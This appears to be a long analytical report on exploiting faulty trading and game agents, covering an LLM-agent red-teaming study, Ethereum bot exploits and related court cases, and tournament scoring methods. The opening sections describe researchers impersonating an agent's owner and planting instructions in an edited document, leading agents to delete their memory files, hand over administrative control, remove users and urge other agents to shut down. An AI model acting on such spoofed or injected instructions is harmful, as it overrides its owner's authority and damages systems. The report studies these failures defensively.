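The most detailed account of models losing track of who is speaking comes from a study that didn't involve games. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own computers, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

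One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent accepted the name without checking the sender, although it again had the information to do so. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave the researcher administrative control.

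Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check a sender's ID against it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but other services the agent uses may not all provide a reliable ID.

Another agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. No attacker was involved. In a game, the same confusion could lead an agent to respond to its own offer.

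A third case resembles a failed sequence check, because an agent never verified whether a document had changed since it helped write it. A researcher had persuaded the agent to help write rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added new instructions. The agent followed these too, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down.

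The agents also resisted many attempts. One refused more than fourteen variations of a request that used fake system tags to claim authority. Two others rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right, but they checked the claim poorly, by asking that same Discord account. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study was a search for weaknesses, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

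### Is a misled model missing a sender check?

The display-name case is a good argument for treating the two as the same fault. The agent accepted an order without checking that it came from the party entitled to give it, and the proposed fix is to compare IDs, as the line missing from B's program would have done. Security researchers often classify the problem this way. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) attributes impersonation to protocols without strong authentication, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, lists impersonation of a registered agent among the threats it addresses.

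The same argument applies to fake notices in a negotiation. If an opponent disguises a message as a ruling from the match server, someone who knew only the protocol could tell from the log that the victim should have ignored it. The same test separated faulty code from weak play in the market.

Magentic Marketplace, however, had the sender check, and the injections still worked. The platform knew who had written each description, but an assistant needed to read it to learn what the restaurant served. B's program could discard C's message entirely, whereas a negotiating agent has to read its opponent's message, use the offer in it and ignore any instruction. Shapira and colleagues argue that no added check can fully guarantee this, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. They regard prompt injection as a structural feature of such systems rather than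 a fixable bug.

The two faults also differ in how an opponent can use them, because an attacker learns much less from a single probe of a model than from one of a program. GPT-5.2 apparently accepted a losing deal in 13 games and refused one in 7 under the same attack, so one success or failure would have been a poor guide to the next game. An attacker facing such models has to estimate both how many opponents have the weakness and how often the attack works on those that do.

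Calling every successful deception a fault in checking is also impractical, because bluffing is part of negotiation. A buyer who falsely claims to have only 20 points to spend is lying about its own budget, under its own name, and a seller bargains badly by believing it. If an evaluator counted such bluffs as protocol errors, little negotiating skill would be left to measure.

Whether a deceptive message exploits something like a programming error depends on which false belief makes it work. A false claim about a budget works even if the victim knows exactly who sent it. A fake ruling works only if the victim believes its opponent's message came from the server or another authority. That mistake is similar enough to a missing sender check to count as the same kind of error, even though it happens only some of the time and can't be fixed with one line of code.

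An evaluator could separate these cases by replaying the same negotiations with a label on every message that names its sender and states that players cannot change the rules. Losses that disappear came from confusion about who sent a message. The remaining losses are harder to interpret, because the model may have bargained poorly or ignored the labels. The labels are only text, and a model that obeys a fake notice may also disregard a real one.

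## Faulty trading programs: losses and court cases

Trading programs also lose real money to each other outside experiments, and three cases are documented publicly well enough to examine. An Ethereum trading bot lost its whole balance in 2022, other Ethereum bots lost about $25 million in 2023, and two day traders exploited a pricing program on the Oslo stock exchange in 2007 and 2008. The last two cases went to court, where judges had to decide whether exploiting another party's program was a crime.

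### 0xbad: a function that obeyed strangers

Ethereum is a public ledger that records payments and stores programs called smart contracts. A contract can hold money, and it runs when someone calls one of its functions. 0xbad, a contract whose address began with 0xbaDc0dE, profited from the order in which trades enter the ledger. Such profit is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions can choose their order, so MEV bots pay for places just before or after other people's trades.

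On 27 September 2022, a trader tried to exchange tokens worth $1.85 million in a market with too little money on the other side, and received $500. Halborn's *Explained* says the trading bot 0xbad then made $1.02 million through a complex follow-up trade. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* puts the gain at 804 WETH, a token worth the same as ether, Ethereum's currency. About 30 minutes later (an hour in other accounts), an attacker took 1,101 WETH, worth about $1.46 million, from the bot. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *MEV bot earns over $1 million in profit*, this was all the ether it held. The bot had apparently held only about 297 WETH before its trade, so the gain made it nearly four times as valuable a target.

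The fault was in the code 0xbad used to take flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, from the exchange dYdX. During a loan, dYdX calls the function `callFunction` in the borrower's contract, and the borrower's code does its trading there. 0xbad's version carried out whatever instructions arrived with the call. As CryptoSlate's *This MEV bot gained and lost over $1M in 1 hour* explains, the attacker used this function to make the bot approve a transfer of its funds.

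This resembles the seller B, whose program sold to anyone who sent ACCEPT. But the obvious sender check, making sure that the call comes from dYdX, would not have been enough. Santander Security Research reproduce the line of code with which dYdX makes the call. It calls whichever contract dYdX's user has named and passes on that user's address. An attacker can therefore ask dYdX to call somebody else's contract, and the call will really come from dYdX. A safe version needs two checks:

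```
callFunction(requester, account, instructions):
    if caller != dYdX: return
    if requester != self: return
    carry_out(instructions)
```

The second check makes sure that the bot itself asked for the loan. Whenever an intermediary delivers a message, the receiver similarly needs to know both who asked for it and who delivered it.

Anyone could have checked 0xbad for this fault before the theft. The compiled code of Ethereum contracts is public and can be decompiled, as Santander Security Research did with the relevant contracts afterward. The attacker may have found the fault earlier and waited for the balance to grow, or may have begun looking only when the big trade attracted attention. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because half an hour is not long to find a fault and write an attack.

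CoinDesk's *Ethereum's biggest 'sandwich' bot drained of $7.5 million in ironic exploit* (2026) reports a more recent theft from the bot jaredfromsubway.eth. Over several weeks, the attacker lured the bot with fake tokens and markets that imitated well-known ones. To trade in them, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its funds. The bot did not withdraw these permissions, and the attacker later used them to take more than $7.5 million.

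CoinDesk distinguishes this from a traditional contract bug because the attacker exploited the bot's trading logic. It still resembles B's failure to set `current` to `none` after a sale. In both cases, a permission given for one trade remained valid after that trade ended.

### $25 million in 12 seconds

jaredfromsubway.eth is a sandwich bot, as were the bots that lost money in April 2023. A sandwich bot looks for someone who is about to buy a token. It buys the token first, lets the other purchase push the price up, and then sells. The bot's two trades must fall on either side of the other person's, so its operator relies on nobody changing the order. The operator also relies on secrecy, because anyone who saw the plan in time could take advantage of it.

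Most validators, the participants who add new blocks to Ethereum, use software called MEV-Boost to get blocks assembled by specialists called builders. A relay passes each block from its builder to the validator. The relay first shows the validator only the header, a summary of the block, and reveals the transactions only after the validator signs the header. The signature is supposed to commit the validator to the block before it knows what the block contains.

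Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, found a way round this. They had acquired 16 validators, according to ForkLog. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, draws on the court's opinion to describe the method:

1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and sandwich bots arranged trades around them.
2. The brothers' validator signed the block's header with two important fields set to zero.
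3. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields and handed over the contents of the block.
4. The brothers substituted transactions of their own.

At the trial, prosecutors showed an example in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC, a digital dollar, for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens. This purchase makes sense only as the first half of a sandwich trade, in which the bot is meant to resell the tokens moments later at a much higher price. The brothers interrupted the sequence before the bot could sell.

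The check was therefore missing from the relay, which played a role similar to a match server's. The bots made valid trades and accepted no message they should have refused. A bot with flawless code would have lost just as much on the same trades. But the operators chose to risk millions of dollars on a relay they did not control, and a more cautious strategy would have limited the loss.

### Was it fraud?

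The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* describes the original accusation from May 2024. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers had fraudulently gained access to private transactions and altered them. The brothers had allegedly prepared for months by studying their victims' trading behaviour and setting up shell companies to hide their identities. The main charge was wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it.

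Prosecutors had to identify that false statement. One candidate was the header with the two zeros, and another was an implied promise. In a proposed brief supporting the brothers, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), which lobbies for decentralised finance, summarised the prosecution's theory that anyone who serves as a validator implicitly promises to behave as a legitimate one, and that the brothers had broken that promise.

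The defence replied that the brothers had used a legitimate trading strategy. The DeFi Education Fund added that Ethereum has no terms of use and that validators agree to no code of conduct. The protocol guides them through rewards and costs, assuming they will pursue their own profit. The group argued that it would therefore be unfair for people to learn of a new rule by being prosecuted under it. The group's brief also cited Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, who had written that if "code is law", both sides were playing a fair game. His remark helps the defence only if code is law, and much of the dispute was about whether it is.

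The jury could not agree either, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. ForkLog reports that jurors repeatedly asked during the trial for definitions of words like "unlawful" and "misleading". Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* explains that the jury had to decide who, if anyone, had been the victim of fraud, not what had happened. Prosecutors wanted a retrial, but DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke would not set a date until she had ruled on the brothers' request for an acquittal.

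Clarke granted that request on 16 November 2026 and ordered the case closed, so there will be no second trial. Chowdhary quotes her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay, which received the fields, never read them. Clarke accepted that the scheme might have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost but did not think this made it fraud. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes another of her reasons, that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

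In the three-agent market, this reasoning gives B a stronger claim of fraud if its program has a weak check on names than if it has none, even though a program with no check is easier to exploit. Suppose C accepts A's offer under its own name and B's program never compares the names. C has not lied, so B has no claim of fraud. If B's program does compare names and C gets past the check by forging A's, the false name is material because it changes what the program does.

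The consequence is less odd given that fraud is a crime of deception. Other laws also protect computers, but prosecutors did not charge the brothers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Her ruling concerns the evidence at one trial and does not make every such exploit legal.

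The defence had compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, whom a court had also cleared of fraud. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how Eisenberg bought large amounts of a token to raise its price, then borrowed against the inflated value of a position he held on the platform Mango Markets. He borrowed over $100 million, nearly everything the platform had. The legal argument may apply to both cases, but the methods differed. Eisenberg moved a price that a program relied on, without sending a malformed message or needing a missing check. His method was much closer to that of the two Norwegian traders.

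### Timber Hill's pricing program

Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading, used a program to offer shares for sale on the Oslo exchange and bid for the same shares at a slightly lower price, aiming to earn the difference. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program's weakness was that it moved both prices after every trade, regardless of how many shares were traded.

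Two day traders discovered this independently. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They would buy a large block of shares, make several small purchases to push the price up, and then sell everything back to Timber Hill. Here is how that works with invented numbers, if the program moves its prices by 1 after each trade:

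| Trader's action | Price per share | Program's next prices (to buy / to sell) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 99 / 101 |
| Buys 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 / 102 |
| Buys 10 shares, five times | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 | 105 / 107 |
| Sells 1,000 shares | 105 | 104 / 106 |
| Sells the other 50 shares | 104 | 103 / 105 |

The trader pays 106,200 and receives 110,200, for a profit of 4,000. If the program had instead moved its prices by 1 for every thousand shares traded, the 50 extra shares would have had almost no effect. The trader would have had to sell shares for about 100 each after paying 101 or more for them.

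The real traders usually completed the sequence in a few minutes, before anyone else could disturb it. They chose shares that few other people traded. They also used the method in reverse, pushing the price down before buying. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 cases and the other with 30, all dating from between November 2007 and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per case, and some attempts lost money.

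Judging by the log, Timber Hill's program had a weak strategy rather than a protocol error. Someone who knew only the exchange's rules could read the whole log without finding an order that the program should have refused. The traders' orders were real, and they paid for the shares. A best response calculated from the legal moves alone would have found this exploit, but not the one against 0xbad.

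Such a rule may well have been a programming mistake, since a competent trader would probably not choose it. But a mistake in choosing prices is different from a mistake in checking messages, and the distinction is useful to an evaluator because choosing prices well is the skill a trading contest is meant to measure.

### How the Norwegian judges disagreed

The Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

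The Supreme Court judges largely agreed that the trades met the law's definition of manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. They disagreed about an unwritten exception for conduct that the law's wording covers but legislators did not mean to punish.

Judge Webster, writing for the majority, applied the exception but admitted some doubt. Expert witnesses had said that people in the market generally accepted such trading. The two men had acted openly, their trades were small, and Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which made the market more efficient. Webster also argued that a firm might knowingly use an imperfect program because a better one would cost more than the losses, and that it would then be questionable to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to the program's behaviour.

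That last argument is reasonable in general but does not fit Timber Hill very well. The judgment contains no evidence that the firm had knowingly accepted these losses, and its decision to change the program suggests it had not.

Judge Tønder, for the minority, rejected the comparison between the program and an ordinary bad trader. A person who kept losing money would soon notice and stop, but the program continued until the people responsible for it found the error. The traders could therefore create false prices for months. Tønder thought they should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator instead of using it repeatedly. The minority also thought the trading might have affected others. The head of derivatives trading at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

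Tønder's point about persistence applies to all the programs in this report. It is a good reason to expect faulty programs to lose more than equally careless people would, but it doesn't settle whether the person who profits has done wrong. The majority accepted that the program's automatic responses caused the price rises and still voted to acquit.

### Comparing the cases

| | 0xbad | Peraire-Bueno | Timber Hill |
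|---|---|---|---|
| What was broken | The bot's own check on who could give it instructions | The relay's check on a signed header | No check; the pricing rule was weak |
| Who was deceived | No person; the bot obeyed an improper instruction | The bots' operators, who took the bait for ordinary trades; the relay ignored the false fields | Possibly other traders, about the demand for the shares |
| Amount taken | About $1.46 million | About $25 million | About 400,000 kroner before fees |
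| Court decisions | None reported | Mistrial in 2025, acquittal in 2026 | Convictions in 2010, acquittal in 2011, upheld in 2012 |

The courts reached the same result for different reasons. Clarke found no material lie and no market rule against the conduct. In the Norwegian case, the traders had broken the wording of a rule, but the judges decided by a majority of one not to apply it. Neither decision supports a general principle that a programmer must bear the losses from every error.

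Similar tricks can lead to different outcomes depending on the market's rules. The DeFi Education Fund's brief accepts that some American courts have treated spoofing, which means placing orders while secretly planning to cancel them, as fraud, but it notes that the exchanges in those cases had binding rules against it and Ethereum did not. A contest organiser can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in advance which exploits are allowed.

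Openness also mattered more in the Norwegian case than in the New York one. The Norwegian majority counted it in the traders' favor, although Tønder doubted that "full openness" was an apt description. Webster had also noted that it would not be clear to others in the market that one person was behind all the trades. The Peraire-Buenos allegedly used shell companies to hide their identities, which might suggest that they expected trouble. But hiding one's identity is not enough for fraud if nobody relied on a false statement.

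### The gains that nobody reports

These cases don't show how often traders profit from faulty programs. Estimating that would require knowing how many programs had faults and how many attempts to exploit them failed. The public record consists mostly of cases too large or too unusual to overlook. 0xbad lost its funds on a public ledger shortly after a famous trade, and American prosecutors described the Peraire-Bueno scheme as the first of its kind.

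A trader who finds a fault in another trader's program has good reason to take small amounts and keep quiet, because the owner will repair the program once they notice the fault. Even the owner may mistake the losses for ordinary bad trades. On a conventional exchange, outsiders usually can't examine the logs to find out whether a fault caused them.

The Timber Hill case gives some reason to suspect that there are more such gains than are recorded. Two people who did not know each other found the same weakness within months, and both came to the authorities' attention because their trading repeatedly set off the exchange's automatic alarms. Someone who used the same trick less often, or in more heavily traded shares, might never have set one off.

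## What a score measures when some opponents are faulty

A contest organiser has the result of every match, and usually ranks the agents by adding up each one's points. If a few agents are faulty, this total can put the wrong agent first.

Suppose five agents play a round robin in which the two agents in each match split 100 points. S is the soundest player. X plays about as well as the average agent, A, but can also exploit a fault that F1 and F2 share.

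| Points taken | from S | from X | from A | from F1 | from F2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | – | 50 | 100 | 100 | 290 |
| S | – | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 250 |
| A | 40 | 50 | – | 55 | 55 | 200 |
| F1 | 35 | 0 | 45 | – | 50 | 130 |
| F2 | 35 | 0 | 45 | 50 | – | 130 |

X leads by 40 points, although S won all its matches, including the one against X. When the matches are replayed with the fault repaired, X takes only 55 points from each F, as A does, and its total falls to 200. S still has 250 and wins by 50.

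One faulty agent is enough to put X first. If F2 had never entered, X would have beaten S by 190 to 185. But if F2 had entered without the fault, S would have won by 250 to 245. Each faulty agent adds 35 points to X's lead over S, and each repaired one takes away 10:

```
X's lead = 35 × (faulty agents) − 10 × (repaired agents) − 30
```

In a large field of such agents, X finishes ahead of S if more than two in nine have the fault. Only the entry list changes between these cases, not how S or X plays.

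### Other ways to score the same matches

An organiser could count matches won, with half a win for a tie. S then has 4 wins, X and A have 2.5 each, and each F has 0.5. Repairing the fault doesn't change these totals, because X beats the Fs anyway. Under this rule, an exploit can gain at most one win per faulty opponent, but an exploit that turns a loss into a win still counts in full. The rule also treats a 51–49 win the same as a 100–0 win, so a little luck in a close match can matter more than a large difference in skill elsewhere.

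Another rule removes the agent with the lowest total, recalculates the totals without it, and repeats this until one agent is left. F1 and F2 drop out first, leaving S with 120 points and X and A with 90 each, so S wins. An agent that beats every other agent always wins, because it takes more than half the points in each match, so its total is above average at every stage and never the lowest. If no agent beats all the others, a faulty agent can still affect the order in which the rest drop out.

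Elo ratings, familiar from chess, predict the share of points that agent i will take from agent j:

```
predicted share = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))
```

The Bradley–Terry model is Elo's formula on a different scale. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that the best-fitting ratings make every agent's predicted total equal its actual total. In a full round robin, Elo therefore always ranks agents by total points, so X comes first again. The fitted ratings predict that X will beat S by about 59 to 41, although S actually won by 60 to 40. The model has only one number for each agent, so it treats X's success against the Fs as general strength.

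Ratings also depend on which outcomes the organiser fits them to. *CodeClash* fits Elo ratings to the share of tournaments won, which reduces the effect of large margins, though forfeited rounds still count as wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a different method, Nash averaging. It converts each result into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one side's share to the other's, so 60–40 becomes about 0.41 and a tie becomes 0. (A result of 100–0 would be infinite, so 99–1, or about 4.6, replaces it here.) Two imaginary players then each choose an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and the log-odds between their choices are the payoff. The equilibrium of this game sets each opponent's weight, and an agent's score is its weighted average log-odds against those opponents. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

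In the five-agent table, both imaginary players choose S because no agent beats it. All the weight therefore goes to S, and each agent's score depends only on its result against S. The six matches without S have no effect, so repairing the Fs changes no score.

| Agent | Total points | Matches won | Place under elimination | Fitted Elo | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 290 | 2.5 | Joint 2nd | +141 | −0.41 |
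| S | 250 | 4 | 1st | +76 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 2.5 | Joint 2nd | 0 | −0.41 |
| F1 and F2 | 130 | 0.5 | Joint 4th | −108 | −0.62 |

Elo and Nash averaging can disagree in real experiments too. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) compared ten teams of simulated soccer players. Elo ranked one team first and another fifth, although the fifth-placed team won or drew 59.7% of its games against the first. Nash averaging gave weight to three teams, including these two. The three had different styles and no clear order among them.

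### Two winners in computer poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition has ranked programs by more than one rule since it began in 2006. Its "total bankroll" ranking adds up the chips each program wins, and its "instant run-off" repeatedly eliminates the program with the lowest total. Rubin and Watson (2011), in *Computer poker*, explain that the bankroll ranking rewards programs that exploit others as much as possible.

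The two-player no-limit event of 2008 resembled the example closely. *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives every pairing among the four entries, measured in small bets won per hand:

| Program | Average against all opponents | Average without Ballarat | Official place (elimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | 1.378 | −0.618 | 3rd |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 1.023 | 0.251 | 2nd |
| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | 0.367 | 1st |

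Tartanian2 lost to both other programs in this table but took 5.371 bets a hand from Ballarat, the fourth entry. Hyperborean beat every opponent but took only 2.130 bets a hand from Ballarat. Ranking by elimination reversed the order of the top three.

In that year's two-player limit event, GS4-Beta won the bankroll ranking with four wins and four losses. A version of Hyperborean won all eight of its matches but came third, though one of those wins was effectively a tie, at 0.002 bets a hand with a margin of error of 0.014. If we recalculate the averages without the two weakest programs, GUS and Dr. Sahbak, GS4-Beta drops from first to fifth among the remaining seven.

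These tables don't show whether the losing programs had bugs. Dr. Sahbak lost 1.265 bets a hand to one opponent, more than the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand, but a program can also lose that much by betting badly within the rules. The scoring problem is the same either way, because the bankroll ranking depends on how much the leaders win from the weakest entrants.

Later contests often had different winners under the two rules. This happened in both two-player games in 2010 (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2010) and in the no-limit event of 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, reports that Alberta's Hyperborean never lost a match there and won the elimination contest, but Little.Rock won more chips in total by taking them from weak entries.

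In the 2012 two-player limit event, by contrast, Slumbot, a program close to equilibrium, won under both rules. The Alberta team had built its bankroll entry to work out new strategies against particular opponents during play, but it came fourth. The team member suspected that many rivals were also close to equilibrium, which would have left very little to exploit. The ability to exploit opponents can therefore win one contest for a program but be nearly useless in another, depending on the opponents.

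Ranking by total winnings and ranking by elimination can place a program very differently, even when both give the same winner. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) lists Intermission first under both rules. PokerBot5 came second in total winnings, less than 1% behind Intermission, but fifth under elimination. It lost an average of 209 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the four programs ranked above it under elimination.

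### Deliberately weak entrants

A rock-paper-scissors contest needs weak players more than a poker contest does. If everyone played the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random, luck alone would decide the order. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants not to submit a random player, which would finish in the middle and could not "exploit the weaker programs". To make sure there were weak programs, Billings had entrants play a standard set of "dummy bots" as well as each other.

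The contest had two rankings. One added up the margins of all matches, which Billings said would reward the program that most efficiently detected and exploited weaker ones. The other eliminated the lowest finishers until only strong programs remained, so a program could win by beating those narrowly.

Some people in the online discussion doubted that the result would mean much. Randolph Jones argued that any program that does well against some opponents must be vulnerable to others, so the winner would be whoever was lucky in the opponents they faced. Billings replied that the best programs were objectively stronger and that the exact mix of opponents would make little difference. David desJardins then asked why, in that case, the organiser needed to add stupid programs.

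The results give Billings some support. ICGA's *Roshambo* records that Iocaine Powder won in 1999 and came third in 2000 against a different field. But MegaHAL came only third in the first contest, although its author had reported beforehand that it scored 17.5 times as much as the next best program he had tested. Recalculating the 1999 standings without the dummy bots would test more directly how much those bots mattered.

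Tim Dierks's Nostradamus beat the random player every time by working out the state of the random-number generator. In theory, random play can't be exploited, but this program's moves came from a predictable formula. Billings congratulated Dierks on winning an unofficial class and kept Nostradamus out of the real contest, where a flaw in the code would have given it a perfect score against an opponent whose strategy was sound.

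A later site, RPSContest, ignores the margin of victory. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it ranks programs by the share of matches they win and stops a match as soon as one side is certain to win. Random players win about half of their matches, and the best entries win 80% to 90%. A program can still improve its ranking by beating weak opponents.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Someone can double a faulty agent's effect on a total score by entering it twice. In the example, every extra copy of F1 increases X's lead over S by 35 points. The same fault can also recur without any attempt to rig the ranking. In the Darwin Game, eight programs shared one fault because they shared most of their code.

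Balduzzi and colleagues show the effect with three agents that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. All three have the same average score. Adding a second copy of one agent raises the average of the agent that beats it, although no agent plays any better. Nash averaging divides the copied agent's weight between the two copies and leaves all the scores equal.

Their guarantee covers games between two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to games with any number of players, including those in which players share some interests. The method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan for all the players in which no player can raise their average payoff by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. It chooses the equilibrium in which switching would reduce payoffs the most. A strategy's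 rating is the average change in payoff for a player who switches to it from the plan, so ratings are never above zero.

Marris and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a strategy leaves every rating unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages apart from a constant, so S would again come first in the five-agent example. They also tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock had an advantage on average. Simple averages ranked rock first when the population was balanced, and scissors first when most of the population played something close to paper. The deviation ratings were equal in both populations.

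Deviation ratings have also been applied to language models, using results on 18 sets of tasks from the benchmark LiveBench in August 2024. Simple averages and Elo gave almost the same ratings as each other. Deviation ratings tied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first place, each with its own strengths.

The method needs a payoff for every possible combination of players, which is a serious obstacle in larger games. If an agent can take more than one seat, seven agents can fill the six seats of Secret Mafia in 924 ways, even ignoring seat order. The final stage of the MindGames competition had only about 133 games in its small-model division, so most of those combinations never occurred.

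*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a test that an organiser could use on any rating method. The test adds eight copies to a field of eight agents, placing each copy directly above or below its original in every task's ranking, and checks how well each method ranks the original eight. One of the methods tested, Ranked Pairs, comes from voting theory. In ordinary elections, adding copies of a candidate does not change which candidate Ranked Pairs puts first.

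None of these methods repairs a fault, and a faulty agent that is otherwise strong can still distort the ranking. Suppose F1 beats S by 61 to 39, with every other result as before. S beats X, X beats F1, and F1 beats S. Nash averaging now gives about 84% of the weight to S, 8% to X and 7% to F1, and all three tie for first, which moves X up from joint second even though it plays no better than before.

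Ranked Pairs does worse here if we use the point margins. It accepts results in order from the most one-sided to the closest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. It accepts X's 100–0 win over F1, then F1's 61–39 win over S, and so discards S's 60–40 win over X. X comes first because the exploit produced the largest margin. Repeated elimination would still choose S, because F2 goes out first, then F1, and S beats both remaining opponents.

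Nash averaging also has drawbacks when every agent works correctly. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that its weights can jump after a small change in the results, and that it takes the choice of opponents away from the evaluator. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to what it calls "adversarial task selection", in which the equilibrium gives weight to only some of the tasks. An organiser who included a task because users need it may not want that task to have zero weight.

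### Measuring what the faults contributed

Repairing a fault and running the contest again is the clearest way to find out how much the fault affected the ranking. In the example, X drops from 290 to 200, so 90 of its points came from the fault. The repair should change nothing else, because if a programmer also improves F1's strategy, the difference between the two runs no longer shows the effect of the fault alone.

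Luck can hide the difference unless the two runs are closely matched. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that each sequence of 1,000 hands was dealt twice, with the players' seats reversed, and that the programs started afresh after each match. An organiser can similarly deal the same cards, or use the same random numbers, before and after the repair, so that a change in the score is much less likely to come from luck.

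The matches within each run must still differ from one another. In 2016, the poker organisers played extra matches to separate the top four no-limit programs. Waugh (2016) later announced in *ACPC 2016* that these matches had all used the same sequence of cards, because Waugh had generated random seeds in a format the dealing software did not expect. Carnegie Mellon University had originally reported that its program Baby Tartanian8 came first in total winnings and third under elimination. Spice and Froelich, in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, report that it won both. The fault was in the organisers' software rather than in an agent, but correcting it apparently moved Baby Tartanian8 from third place to first under elimination.

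Switching off X's exploit while leaving F1 faulty is also useful. If X then takes only 55 points, the exploit caused the gain. If X still takes 100, F1 is probably failing even without the exploit, like the agent in MindGames that forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

If nobody can repair an entry because its author is unavailable or its code is private, the organiser can score the affected matches as ties, as Billings threatened to do if one program seemed to lose to another on purpose. X would then have 190 points, close to the 200 it earns after a repair. Removing the faulty agents is simpler but discards the information from their other matches.

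Evaluators can publish results by opponent with no extra work, and these results often show which matches to examine. F1 loses 100–0 to X but holds S to 65 and A to 55, which suggests that X is doing something unusual. Similarly, in the 2006 poker results, Teddy beat BluffBot, which finished second, but lost 1.168 bets a hand to Monash BPP, over one and a half times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The loss could be due to a bug or a strategic weakness, and only the hand records could show which.

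An organiser can then report playing strength, exploitation and exploitability separately:

| Agent | Average against S, X and A, excluding itself | Extra points from each faulty opponent | Largest observed shortfall from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| A | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| F1 and F2 | 26.7 | 0 | 50 |

The extra points are an agent's result against the faulty version of F1 minus its result against the repaired version. They show that X and A are equally good players and that X has one additional ability. The last column is a lower bound on exploitability, because a more skilful opponent might do better. In poker, researchers can calculate a best response to a fixed program instead of waiting for a strong opponent to enter. Rubin and Watson recommend the result of this calculation as a convenient measure of a program's robustness. However, a calculation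 restricted to legal bets would miss a fault that only an improper message triggers.

### Is beating weak opponents a real skill?

The best argument for total points is that most agents will meet weak opponents. Billings called a strategy "maximal" if it exploits an opponent's weaknesses, and pointed out that it must take risks to do so. Recognising a pattern, profiting from it and stopping in time is difficult. *An Exploitative Monte-Carlo Poker Agent* (Schweizer, Panitzek and colleagues, 2009) attributes its program's second place in the six-player event of 2008 mostly to exploiting weaker bots, and reports that the program still played fairly well against strong ones. A user who wants to win money at a table full of weak players has good reason to choose it.

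This argument justifies measuring exploitation, but not letting the mix of entrants determine how much it counts. F1 and F2 make up half of X's opponents because two people happened to enter faulty programs. In a market where one seller in twenty has the fault, X's 290 points would be a poor forecast of its profits. The evaluator can instead use the results by opponent to calculate an average for that market. If the sellers are like F1 and its repaired version, X would average 57.25 points and S 65, so S would be the better choice. If half the sellers had the fault, X would average 77.5 and would be the better choice.

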